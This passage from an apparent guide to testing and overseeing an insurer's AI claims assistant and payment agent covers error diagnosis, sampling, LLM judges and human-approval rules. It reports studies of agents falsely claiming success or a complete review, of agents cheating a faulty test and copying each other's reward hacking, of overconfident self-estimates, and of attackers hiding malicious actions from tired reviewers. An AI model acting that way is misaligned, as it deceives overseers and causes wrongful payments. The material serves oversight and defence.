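| False report of success | The agent's note records a proposal that the payment system never received | Check the payment system |

A wrong answer can have several causes. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), which repairs failures in agents that search repeatedly, attributes each failure to the earliest fault that the agent could not have recovered from. It also distinguishes sensible searches that missed the evidence from searches for the wrong thing. For example, if an agent handling a home insurance claim searches for "burst pipe, commercial premises", a better index won't help because the query itself is wrong.

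Reviewers should record the harm as well. Suppose they find 40 errors in a month, of which 25 are failed searches that each cost a handler six minutes. Three others are answers from an outdated edition, each of which led to a £2,000 payment that the insurer didn't owe. The failed searches cost two and a half hours and the outdated answers cost £6,000, so a list sorted only by frequency would send the repair team to the wrong place. (These figures, like the others for the insurer, are illustrative.)

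Invented content may cause fewer errors than people expect. Leung and colleagues used software to sort 832 errors from their own pipeline by cause. Only 34 were attributed to invented content, compared with 229 to passages that the search missed and 178 to misreading.

### Rerunning a case with the correct passages

To find the cause of a wrong answer, a reviewer first identifies the passages that contain the correct answer and checks the log to see whether they reached the model. If they did, the error arose in how the model read them or wrote the answer. If they didn't, the reviewer adds them to the prompt by hand and asks the question again with the same model and instructions.

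The answer that a leak on day 35 is covered came from the 2024 clause. To locate the fault, the reviewer replaces that clause with the 2026 one and runs the model again. If the model now answers no, the search was at fault, and the reviewer then checks whether the right clause was missing from the index, hidden by a wrong date or ranked sixth. If the model still writes "60 days", there is a second fault, and repairing the search alone would not have corrected the answer.

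A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one rerun proves little. The reviewer should run the original and the corrected prompt five times each. An increase from one right answer to five is good evidence that the correction works, but an increase from three to four is too small to show that.

The method also works for agents. For claim 7731, the tester supplies the 2026 clause as the policy search result and lets the run continue. If the agent still proposes £4,200, better retrieval won't prevent similar payment errors.

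Software can do part of this sorting by comparing the passages the model received with those it needed. Leung and colleagues' version identified the same faulty stage as human reviewers in only 57.8% of 377 confirmed errors, and it attributed too many errors to the writing stage. People should therefore diagnose serious errors themselves. Rough labels can still guide repairs. Leung and colleagues used theirs to choose two changes, splitting documents at sentence boundaries and sending the model more passages, and errors fell from 832 to 534.

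### The release test

A release test should consist mostly of questions from real work. The insurer can draw 600 questions at random from the log of its 50-person pilot and have people who know the business write the correct answers. Questions that developers invent tend to be clearer than the ones staff type, such as "leak, house empty 5 wks, covered??"

Random questions will miss rare dangers. A situation that arises once in 2,000 questions has only a 26% chance of appearing among 600 random questions. The insurer therefore adds 100 dangerous cases, including a question aimed at the redundancy guide, a customer who renewed just after the policy changed, and an answer that depends on an exception in the next clause. For the payment agent, it adds claims the agent should not pay and an invoice with a hidden instruction.

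Each planted case needs its own check, because otherwise a failed case may only mean that the tester wrote a bad question. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in files. They then confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they had removed it.

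The two sets need separate scores. Only the score on the 600 items estimates the error rate in daily use, because the insurer chose the other 100 for being hard. A single serious failure among those 100 should still block the release.

The owner should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because a team with a launch date can find reasons to accept almost any score. Suppose the owner will tolerate a true error rate of up to 3%. If the pass mark is at most 10 errors in 600 questions, an assistant with a 3% error rate would pass only about one time in thirty, but one with a 2% rate would fail about two times in three. A test of 2,000 questions that allows at most 47 errors would be almost as strict on the 3% assistant but would pass the 2% assistant 88% of the time. The insurer has to choose between writing 1,400 more answers and sometimes delaying a system that is good enough.

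Testers must rerun the test whenever the model, the instructions or the documents change. They should compare the results question by question, because a change that corrects 15 answers and breaks 12 others moves the error rate by only half a point. In Leung and colleagues' improved pipeline, errors fell by a third overall while cases of invented content rose from 34 to 53. After a small document change, it may be enough to rerun the questions on the affected subject and the dangerous cases. After a change of model, the insurer should rerun every question. It should also withhold 200 of the questions from the developers, who might otherwise tune the system to the test.

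Repeated runs also help here. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that a single run finds only about half of the detectable hallucinations, and recommends three runs where missing a hallucination matters. The errors that remained in that system were mostly slightly wrong thresholds, or values the model had retained from an older guideline, and rarely inventions. The 60-day limit is the same kind of mistake.

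### What a clean result allows

Suppose the payment agent handles 300 random test claims without an error. The true error rate could still be about 1%. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, and the highest rate that leaves this chance at 5% is the solution of

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no errors in *n* random cases, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*.

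A 1% rate, as assumed earlier, could cost the insurer £20,000 a week. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require 3,000 clean cases. In the first stage, when handlers separately assess 50 claims a week, 300 cases take six weeks and 3,000 take more than a year. Few companies will wait that long, which is one reason to keep the payment cap and the reviewers even after a perfect test.

The rule assumes that the cases are random and independent. Three hundred claims from a dry month are weak evidence of how often the agent will err in the week after a storm. If every test claim came from a customer on the current policy, the agent had no chance to use the outdated one.

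### Sampling answers in live use

At a 2% error rate, the assistant gives 200 wrong answers a week. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the insurer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.01^2} \approx 750$$

random checks. If a thorough check takes five minutes, that is about 63 hours of work. Checking 200 answers a week takes 17 hours and gives the insurer its estimate after about four weeks.

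The insurer also sets an alert so that it doesn't have to wait four weeks to act if something has broken. If reviewers find 10 or more errors in a week's 200 checks, the software notifies the system's owner, who can stop it.

| True error rate | Errors expected in 200 checks | Chance of an alert that week | Average wait for an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 0.7% | 2½ years |
| 3% | 6 | 8% | 12 weeks |
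| 4% | 8 | 28% | 3½ weeks |
| 5% | 10 | 55% | Just under 2 weeks |

A rise from 2% to 5% therefore takes about two weeks to detect on average, during which staff receive roughly 1,000 wrong answers. Lowering the limit to 8 errors would shorten the wait to about nine days but cause a false alarm roughly every 20 weeks. Both the alert and the four-week estimate would often miss a rise to 3%. Some errors, such as disclosing a confidential file, should trigger an alert after a single occurrence.

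An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one subject. If the assistant gets 10% of 1,000 weekly questions about home claims wrong, and 1.1% of the other 9,000, the overall rate is still about 2%. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 home claims questions. The insurer should therefore take extra samples from collections where errors do the most harm and report those results separately.

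Reading extra conversations can also reveal new kinds of fault. *MATRI* (2026) describes a weekly review of live conversations with a maternal health assistant, after greetings and duplicates had been removed. Reviewers looked for missed emergencies, unnecessary escalations and failures to use earlier messages. They used the review to find problems, not to estimate an error rate, because the filtered conversations were no longer a random sample.

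Reviewers miss errors too. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two annotators read the same 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One flagged 15 and the other 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had overlooked a real defect. The insurer can estimate how much a single reviewer misses by having two people separately check part of its sample.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Suppliers sell automatic monitoring, but there is little evidence that it works. According to the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), most sources on monitoring generative AI make claims about live use without testing those claims. They more often report how many teams use a product than how many errors it finds.

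### Why complaints undercount errors

Complaints are an unreliable measure of the error rate, though counting them would be much cheaper than paying people to check answers. Staff can report only the errors they recognise, and a wrong answer with a citation looks like a right one. Suppose they recognise one in five wrong answers and report one in ten of those. The insurer's 200 wrong answers would then produce four complaints a week. If the error rate rose to 5%, there would be ten, but a reminder about the feedback button could cause the same increase.

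People seldom use thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied 372 users of a chat assistant for programmers over nine weeks and about 36,000 turns. These ratings produced far less data than the tone of users' messages.

Complaints are also a biased sample. A handler who gets no answer will notice at once, but a customer who receives £4,200 that the insurer didn't owe has no reason to complain, and neither does the handler who gave them the good news. The insurer should investigate every complaint, because each one may point to a fault that affects many other people, but it can't treat a month with few complaints as evidence of a low error rate.

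### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Two hundred checks cover only 2% of the week's 10,000 answers. A language model used as a judge can mark all of them, but it makes mistakes, so the share it flags can differ from the true error rate.

Suppose the judge flags 8% of answers. On answers that people have already marked, it catches 80% of the wrong ones and passes 95% of the good ones, which means that it wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If the true error rate is *e*, then

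$$0.08 = 0.80\,e + 0.05\,(1-e)$$

$$e = \frac{0.08 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.75} = 4\%$$

In a week of 10,000 answers, 400 are wrong, and the judge flags 320 of them. It also flags 480 of the 9,600 correct answers. The uncorrected error rate is therefore 8%, twice the true rate of 4%, and 60% of the flags are false alarms.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a range that allows for uncertainty about the judge. If the insurer measured its judge on 100 wrong answers and 300 good ones, the 4% estimate would have a range of roughly 1% to 7%. Marking 900 more good answers would narrow it to about 2% to 6%. Marking more wrong ones would hardly help, because the false alarm rate is measured on good answers, and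 when errors are rare, a small mistake in that rate affects thousands of them.

The insurer might do better without the judge if it only wanted one estimate. Checking 1,300 randomly chosen answers, the same number, would give a range of about 3% to 5%. But the insurer can reuse a judge every week without marking another 1,300 answers. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of wrong answers changes, as long as the judge's two accuracy rates stay the same. A new judge, a new model behind the assistant or a new type of question could change those rates, so people have to keep marking some answers.

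They also have to mark the insurer's own answers. Ding and colleagues found that a checker's performance on one dataset poorly predicted its performance on another.

Human marks can also support an alert directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human marks with a judge's verdicts on many more answers. In one simulated decline, the error rate passed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, a modest improvement over a method without the judge, which raised it at about step 530.

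#### When the judge flags nothing

The correction fails when the judge flags too few answers. If the insurer's judge flagged 4%, the formula would give −1.3%, which would mean that at least one of the accuracy rates is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues describe a more extreme case at a company that supplies ordering agents to food and drink brands. The automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. By the rule of three, a gate that misses all 23 probably catches no more than 13% of such defects. When a gate flags nothing, no formula can estimate the true defect rate from its results alone.

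The judge had recorded many of the problems, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But its marking scheme covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes about faulty order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The gate didn't use those marks anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

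Zhang and colleagues work for the supplier and generated conversations harder than ordinary orders, so other companies will get different numbers. Any company could have a disconnected gate. To test for one, the insurer can plant ten known bad answers a month and confirm that each produces an alert that reaches a person.

#### Combining judges and people

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) draws on two and a half years of data from deployed agents. For one agent, an LLM judge working alone correctly assessed whether a task was complete in 76% of cases, compared with 68% for people alone and 82% for people working with the judge. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so the differences could partly be due to chance.

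A judge can also direct people to the answers most worth checking. In the cardiology study, claims that the system had accepted but a judge disputed were wrong more than twelve times as often as randomly chosen claims. The insurer could have people check disputed answers about what a customer is owed. It should keep the results of these checks out of the random sample, or the error rate will look much too high.

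### Checking outcomes instead of the agent's report

Errors by agents are also difficult to measure because an agent's final message describes its own work, and that description can be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has refunded $686 to their card when the database has no record of a refund.

Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer service runs by eight families of models. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (6% of all runs) ended with a false claim of success. Such claims occurred in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The independent check may explain the difference, though only one setting had such a check.

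Such claims also occur in real work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for programmers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Where users challenged a claim and the agent admitted the fault, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studied failures described by users and classed 10.3% of them as agents misreporting what they had done.

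Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files, each set small enough for the model to read at once. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. At the insurer, an agent may therefore write "I checked every document in the claim file" without having opened the letter about the empty house.

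The insurer should check the business systems instead:

| The agent's report | The check |
|---|---|
| "I proposed £1,850 on claim 6204" | The payment system holds one proposal for that claim and that amount |
| "I read the whole claim file" | The tool log shows that the agent opened every document |
| "There was no earlier payment" | The payment ledger has none |
| "The leak is within the policy limit" | The days empty, from the claim record, are within the limit for the edition in force |

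Ordinary software can run these checks on all 1,000 proposals a week, so the insurer doesn't need to sample proposals for them. The checks must not reuse the agent's search results. Claim 7731 existed, the proposed £4,200 matched the invoice and there had been no earlier payment, so the proposal would have passed the first three checks that applied to it. Only the last check would have stopped it, and only if the software took the limit from the policy record rather than from the passage the agent had found.

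An agent can reach a correct result through a bad procedure. Advani cites another study in which 27% to 78% of apparent successes involved a breach of the rules, such as skipping a required check. An agent that never checks the fraud flag will propose the right amount on most claims, because most claims are honest. The required steps therefore have to be confirmed in the tool log.

Having a language model read the agent's record of its work is a weaker alternative. None of the five judges that Advani tested did much better than chance at separating false successes from real ones, mainly because they treated confident closing language as evidence. Yang and colleagues had better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and specific instructions on comparing each claim with the records. With those instructions, the model scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful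 reports, compared with about 80% when it was simply asked to find false claims. This kind of judge could be useful for statements that no database can settle, such as why the agent rejected an invoice.

### When agents copy one another's cheating

These checks treat each agent's errors as separate, but when agents can see each other's work, one agent's bad habit can spread to the rest of the team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this with reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. The paper covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in.

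Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating, and 7% of agents working alone did this.

Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, marked "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated because of one sentence in the team's instructions, under which code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

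Catching cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated, probably because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. Where the record carried no "accepted" label, one warning cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. After the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

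The habit could also carry over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This is another reason to start the payment agent on each claim with nothing saved from the previous one.

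Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

The model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so an organisation can't assume that one developer's models are always safer. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. It is still unknown how often a first cheat arises in a company's own agents.

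The insurer has one payment agent but might later divide the work among twenty that share a log of accepted proposals. Suppose the automatic check compares the number of days a house stood empty with the policy limit, and passes any claim where that field is blank. If one agent leaves the field blank and the check accepts its proposal, the other nineteen can find that proposal in the log and could copy it. The error rate could rise from 1% on Monday to 30% by Wednesday, and reviewers who sample claims weekly would discover the increase late.

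Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. For the insurer, that would mean keeping some of the outcome checks out of the agents' instructions and logs. The agents also have little need to read each other's proposals, so the simplest protection is not to share them. If they must share a log, the insurer can remove rejected work from it, although nobody has yet tested whether that stops the spread.

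Testing agents one at a time would miss this problem. The insurer can run the team on 100 test claims in a copy of its systems, then repeat the run with one bad but accepted proposal in the shared log. If bad proposals rise from 2 to 20, the agents are copying the planted one, and the insurer should separate the agents before release.

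## Deciding which actions need human approval

The insurer knows roughly how often its payment agent is wrong, based on its tests and checks. It still has to decide which actions a person must review, and when. Reviewing all 1,000 weekly proposals would take 50 hours, and a reviewer with that many may examine few of them properly.

### Four forms of human intervention

At an approval point, a person must approve the action before the agent takes it. Under supervision, the agent continues unless the person watching interrupts it. This suits slow work, such as a two-hour search through old claims, but a payment can go out before anyone can stop it. Review afterwards means examining completed actions, singly or in batches. It is too late to stop a wrong payment but can reveal a fault that would have affected the next hundred. In a handover, a person takes over the case and starts again from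 the claim file instead of the agent's proposal. If that takes a handler 20 minutes, 50 handovers a week take about 17 hours. These figures are illustrative, like the others for the insurer.

Products often combine these forms. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, describe three levels in OpenAI's Operator agent. It asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who changes the details before the action runs. Luo and Leon-Garcia point out that an agent can also pause to ask for information instead of permission. On a leak claim, asking when the customer moved out may be more useful than asking someone to approve £4,200.

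IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first and strictest, a person approves everything the agent does. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. At the fourth, people only observe the agent. The insurer's agent is at the second level because its charter doesn't let it release money. If the insurer stopped requiring approval for small payments, the agent would move to the third.

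### Triggers and how they fail

IMDA lists four kinds of approval point:

- **High-stakes actions and decisions**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- **Outlier behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
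- **Limits that users set themselves**, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

The list is a sensible start, but the insurer needs to define "high-stakes" using triggers that software can test. Each trigger will miss some high-stakes actions.

Irreversibility is usually a matter of degree. A bank may be able to recall a payment within an hour but not a week later. An action that is easy to undo can also trigger one that is harder to undo. For example, an agent might correct a date in a claim record, which anyone could change back, but the new date might cause another system to close the claim overnight. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, recommends stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to recover from. These safeguards work only if whoever labels the actions has considered their later effects.

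A payment limit is much easier to enforce, but the only harm it can catch is a large single payment. If an outdated clause leads to 60 wrong payments of £400, the insurer loses £24,000 even though no payment reaches a £500 limit. Dishonest customers may also discover the limit and claim £490.

The trigger for legal effects comes from data protection law. In the UK, new rules on automated decisions replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the data protection regulator (the ICO) lists providing or denying insurance among the matters that can make a decision significant. This trigger fails when a partial refusal is recorded as a payment. If a customer claims £2,600 and the agent proposes £1,850, it has refused £750, but the log shows only a payment. The software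 therefore has to compare each proposal with the amount claimed. The ICO also expects a person to consider each significant decision before it takes effect, unless the company treats the decision as automated and provides the safeguards for automated decisions. Occasional spot checks don't count as human involvement.

Alerts for unusual behaviour miss errors that look ordinary, such as the payment on claim 7731. If an error has been present since launch, it is part of the baseline that the software uses to detect unusual behaviour. After a storm, almost every claim looks unusual. These alerts are better at catching an agent that uses an existing permission in a new way. In a case study from IMDA, Tencent's coding assistant asks for approval again if a command looks riskier than earlier ones of the same type that the user approved, for example because it also writes an unexpected file.

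Conflicting sources should be a good reason to ask a person, but ordinary retrieval does not detect them. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh and Hasan, 2026), a language model compared each new passage with similar ones already in the index, and a user settled any conflict before the passage was added. In a test on documents with contradictory revisions, this cut the share of affected questions that received contaminated passages from 85% to 18%. The system also warns when top-ranked passages disagree, but it can do so only if the search returns both passages. On claim 7731, the insurer's search returned only the 2024 clause, so there would have been no warning. The insurer would also need to limit comparisons to documents that apply to the same dates, because its two policy editions are supposed to differ.

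A customer's request for review can expose mistakes that no internal check would find, because customers know facts about their own case, such as when they left the house. In the UK, customers can ask for a person to review a significant decision that was fully automated. Companies normally have a month to respond, with two more for complex requests, according to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). But customers who received too much won't ask for a review, and neither will those who don't realise that software made the decision.

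### The model's own confidence

Asking the agent how sure it is and sending the doubtful cases to a person is the least reliable trigger for human approval, although it would take the least effort. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 hard programming tasks, then had a second agent running on the same model inspect each solution and estimate the chance that it worked.

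| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Ability to tell successes from failures (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The last column matters more to the insurer than the large gap between the first two. If its agent is right 99% of the time, the average estimate can't be more than one percentage point too high. The insurer needs the estimates to be lower for the ten bad payments than for the 990 good ones. With a score of 0.58, and assuming the estimates follow bell curves, the 200 proposals with the lowest estimates would include about three of the ten bad payments, compared with two if the 200 were picked at random.

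On claim 7731, the agent had no reason to doubt the outdated clause. In the programming tests, plausible solutions seem to have similarly raised the reviewing agents' confidence. Telling the agents to look for bugs lowered their estimates, but for GPT-5.2 Codex the estimates fell equally for good and bad solutions, so it became less confident without getting better at telling them apart.

Those models are about a year old, and newer ones may rank their work better. Later evidence is mixed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence scores were useful for ranking cases but needed recalibration before they could be used as probabilities. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that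 used only the step number. Averages over whole runs also hid overconfidence in later steps, when an agent tends to reach the payment tool.

Models also differ in how uncertain a prediction must be before they escalate the decision to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, along with a stated accuracy for each prediction. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, so they would usually escalate even if a prediction was certain to be correct. An insurer that changed models could therefore have far fewer or far more cases sent for review, even if its rules stayed the same.

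Explaining the costs helped models that could reason at length. GPT-5-mini, for example, made the cheaper choice in 87% of cases, up from 65%. A small model trained to do the calculation got almost every case right, but its score dropped to about 84% when it wasn't told how accurate its predictions were. The hard part is therefore knowing one's own error rate, not doing the arithmetic. The insurer has measured that rate, so ordinary software can do the calculation. Organisations can still add a review when an agent expresses doubt, but they should never skip one because it expresses confidence.

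### A cost rule

A review is worth paying for when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

$$p \times L \times c > k$$

Here *p* is the probability that the proposal is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes through, *c* the reviewer's chance of catching the error and *k* the cost of the review. Suppose 1% of proposals are wrong, the whole payment is at stake, reviewers catch 80% of errors and a review costs £4, including overheads. The threshold is

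$$L = \frac{k}{p \times c} = \frac{4}{0.01 \times 0.80} = £500$$

For a £4,200 payment, the review prevents an expected loss of £33.60. For a £200 payment it prevents £1.60, less than it costs.

If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the threshold rises to £2,000, so under the rule, a company with careless reviewers would review fewer payments. The arithmetic is correct, but improving the reviews is worth far more than adjusting the threshold. If the average payment is £2,000, reviewing all 1,000 proposals costs the insurer £4,000 a week. At a 20% catch rate, the reviews prevent only £4,000 of losses, so the insurer gains nothing, but at 80% they would prevent £16,000.

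The published versions of the rule make different assumptions about the reviewer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that escalation always prevents the error, so *c* is 1. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers junior agents that can pass work to a senior agent, and compares the senior's chance of being right with the junior's. Under that version, a senior that is right 80% of the time should never take over from a junior that is right 99% of the time. This differs from the insurer's case because the senior replaces the junior's answer, while the insurer's reviewer only has to spot a fault in the agent's answer.

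Reviewers also reject good proposals. If they wrongly reject 1% of them, and each mistake costs £50 in delay and extra work, every review costs about 50p more and the threshold rises to roughly £560. The estimate of *L* matters more. If a typical error overpays by a quarter of the amount instead of all of it, the £500 threshold becomes £2,000. The error rate also varies between types of claim, so the insurer should calculate a threshold for each type whose error rate it has measured. If 5% of proposals on empty homes are wrong, for example, those for £100 or more need review.

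### Decisions that need a person whatever the sum says

The rule counts only the insurer's losses. When the agent wrongly refuses a £2,000 claim, the insurer keeps £2,000, so the rule counts the error as a gain. No threshold can correct this, which is a stronger reason than any error rate for leaving refusals and reductions to a handler. The law also supports this, as already noted in the charter.

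Some losses can't sensibly be measured in money. A £300 payment for a broken freezer is minor for most customers but urgent for someone who stores insulin in it. The ICO warns that a decision with little effect on most people can be significant for someone at risk. Unless a company can reliably identify the people at risk, it should apply the safeguards to everyone.

The rule also depends on a stable error rate, and the rate isn't stable when somebody is trying to cause errors. The insurer may see no fraudulent change of bank details in 5,000 requests and then get 40 in a week because a gang has found a weakness. Changes of bank details should therefore go to a person for approval, even if no fraud has been found in past requests.

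Finally, people may be owed an explanation from someone who can change the outcome, however accurate the agent is. The recruitment company X0PA, another of IMDA's case studies, lets agents score and rank job applicants but keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection.

### When more reviews let more danger through

The cost rule treats each review as separate, although a reviewer may make worse decisions after many reviews in one day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores what follows if every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

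Turan, an independent researcher, collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Most were deliberately difficult, including disguised commands to delete files and harmless commands that looked alarming. Three raters then labelled the same actions. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A "pragmatic" rater considered 87 actions safe, while a "cautious" one considered 45 safe.

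Next, a guard made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. This reviewer was perfect up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then tired. At review number *n*, the chance of catching a dangerous action was

$$R(n) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ n - C)\bigr)$$

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 70% at the 40th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan tried different thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that either the guard allowed or the reviewer missed.

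| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a guard that escalated 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. By 250, neither guard gave much protection.

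Turan did not run a human study. The three raters were language-model personas, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. The finding that escalating everything is worse follows largely from that curve, as Turan acknowledges. The labels were one person's judgement, and all the results come from the same 125 actions. Turan also limits the argument to subjective judgements whose consequences appear late. This excludes areas such as bank fraud where the truth eventually emerges, while insurance claims fall in between.

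The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how many bad payments the insurer's reviewers would miss. The simulation is still a useful warning about the cost rule, because *c* may fall as the number of reviews rises. Reviewing an extra £510 payment could cost £4 and also make the reviewer less likely to notice the next £4,200 mistake.

### Every action, or only some

The best argument for requiring human approval for every payment is that nobody knows in advance which ones are bad. Every trigger misses some bad payments, and claim 7731 would not have set off most triggers. Full approval also means that a named person has agreed to each payment. It takes little time at low volumes, and in the first stage, reviewing 50 claims a week takes two and a half hours.

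Those who favour selective approval reply that people can approve an action without checking it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* describes users who approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention, and Bengio and colleagues report that Microsoft, Perplexity and Anthropic have all raised similar concerns or argued for escalating less. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive, because most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and even a perfect reviewer of the insurer's agent would approve 99%.

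Companies are divided over how many AI actions need human approval. Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, reports a survey of 518 US executives at companies with an AI policy. Of these, 26% reported that people approved every action they feasibly could, 29% most actions, 30% only high-stakes ones and 15% none. Gillespie concludes that approving everything produces no better output, but the survey didn't measure output, and Zapier, which commissioned it, sells a tool for selective approval. Among executives whose companies had suffered problems with unsupervised AI, 49% thought they now had too much oversight, against 9% of the others. Heavy oversight may cause problems, or companies that check more may find more of them.

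The insurer can calculate whether small payments need review. Suppose 400 of its 1,000 weekly proposals are below £500 and average £250. They make up 40% of the reviews but only 5% of the £2 million at stake. If reviewers catch 20% of errors when they check everything, exempting the small payments would prevent more losses from bad payments if they then caught more than about 21% of errors in the rest. That is a very small improvement to ask for when their workload has fallen by 40%. The four bad payments a week among the small ones would cost about £1,000, while reviewing all 400 would cost £1,600.

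Selective approval is therefore better once the insurer has measured its error rate, but until then full approval is better. Somebody should still check a random 20 of the small payments each week. If one fault affected 60 of the 400 small payments, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

### The insurer's decision table

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns (2026)* recommends applying prohibitions first, then automatic permissions for low-risk actions, and sending whatever remains to a person. Very broad categories of actions block safe ones, and very fine categories need constant maintenance. In the table below, the first matching row applies.

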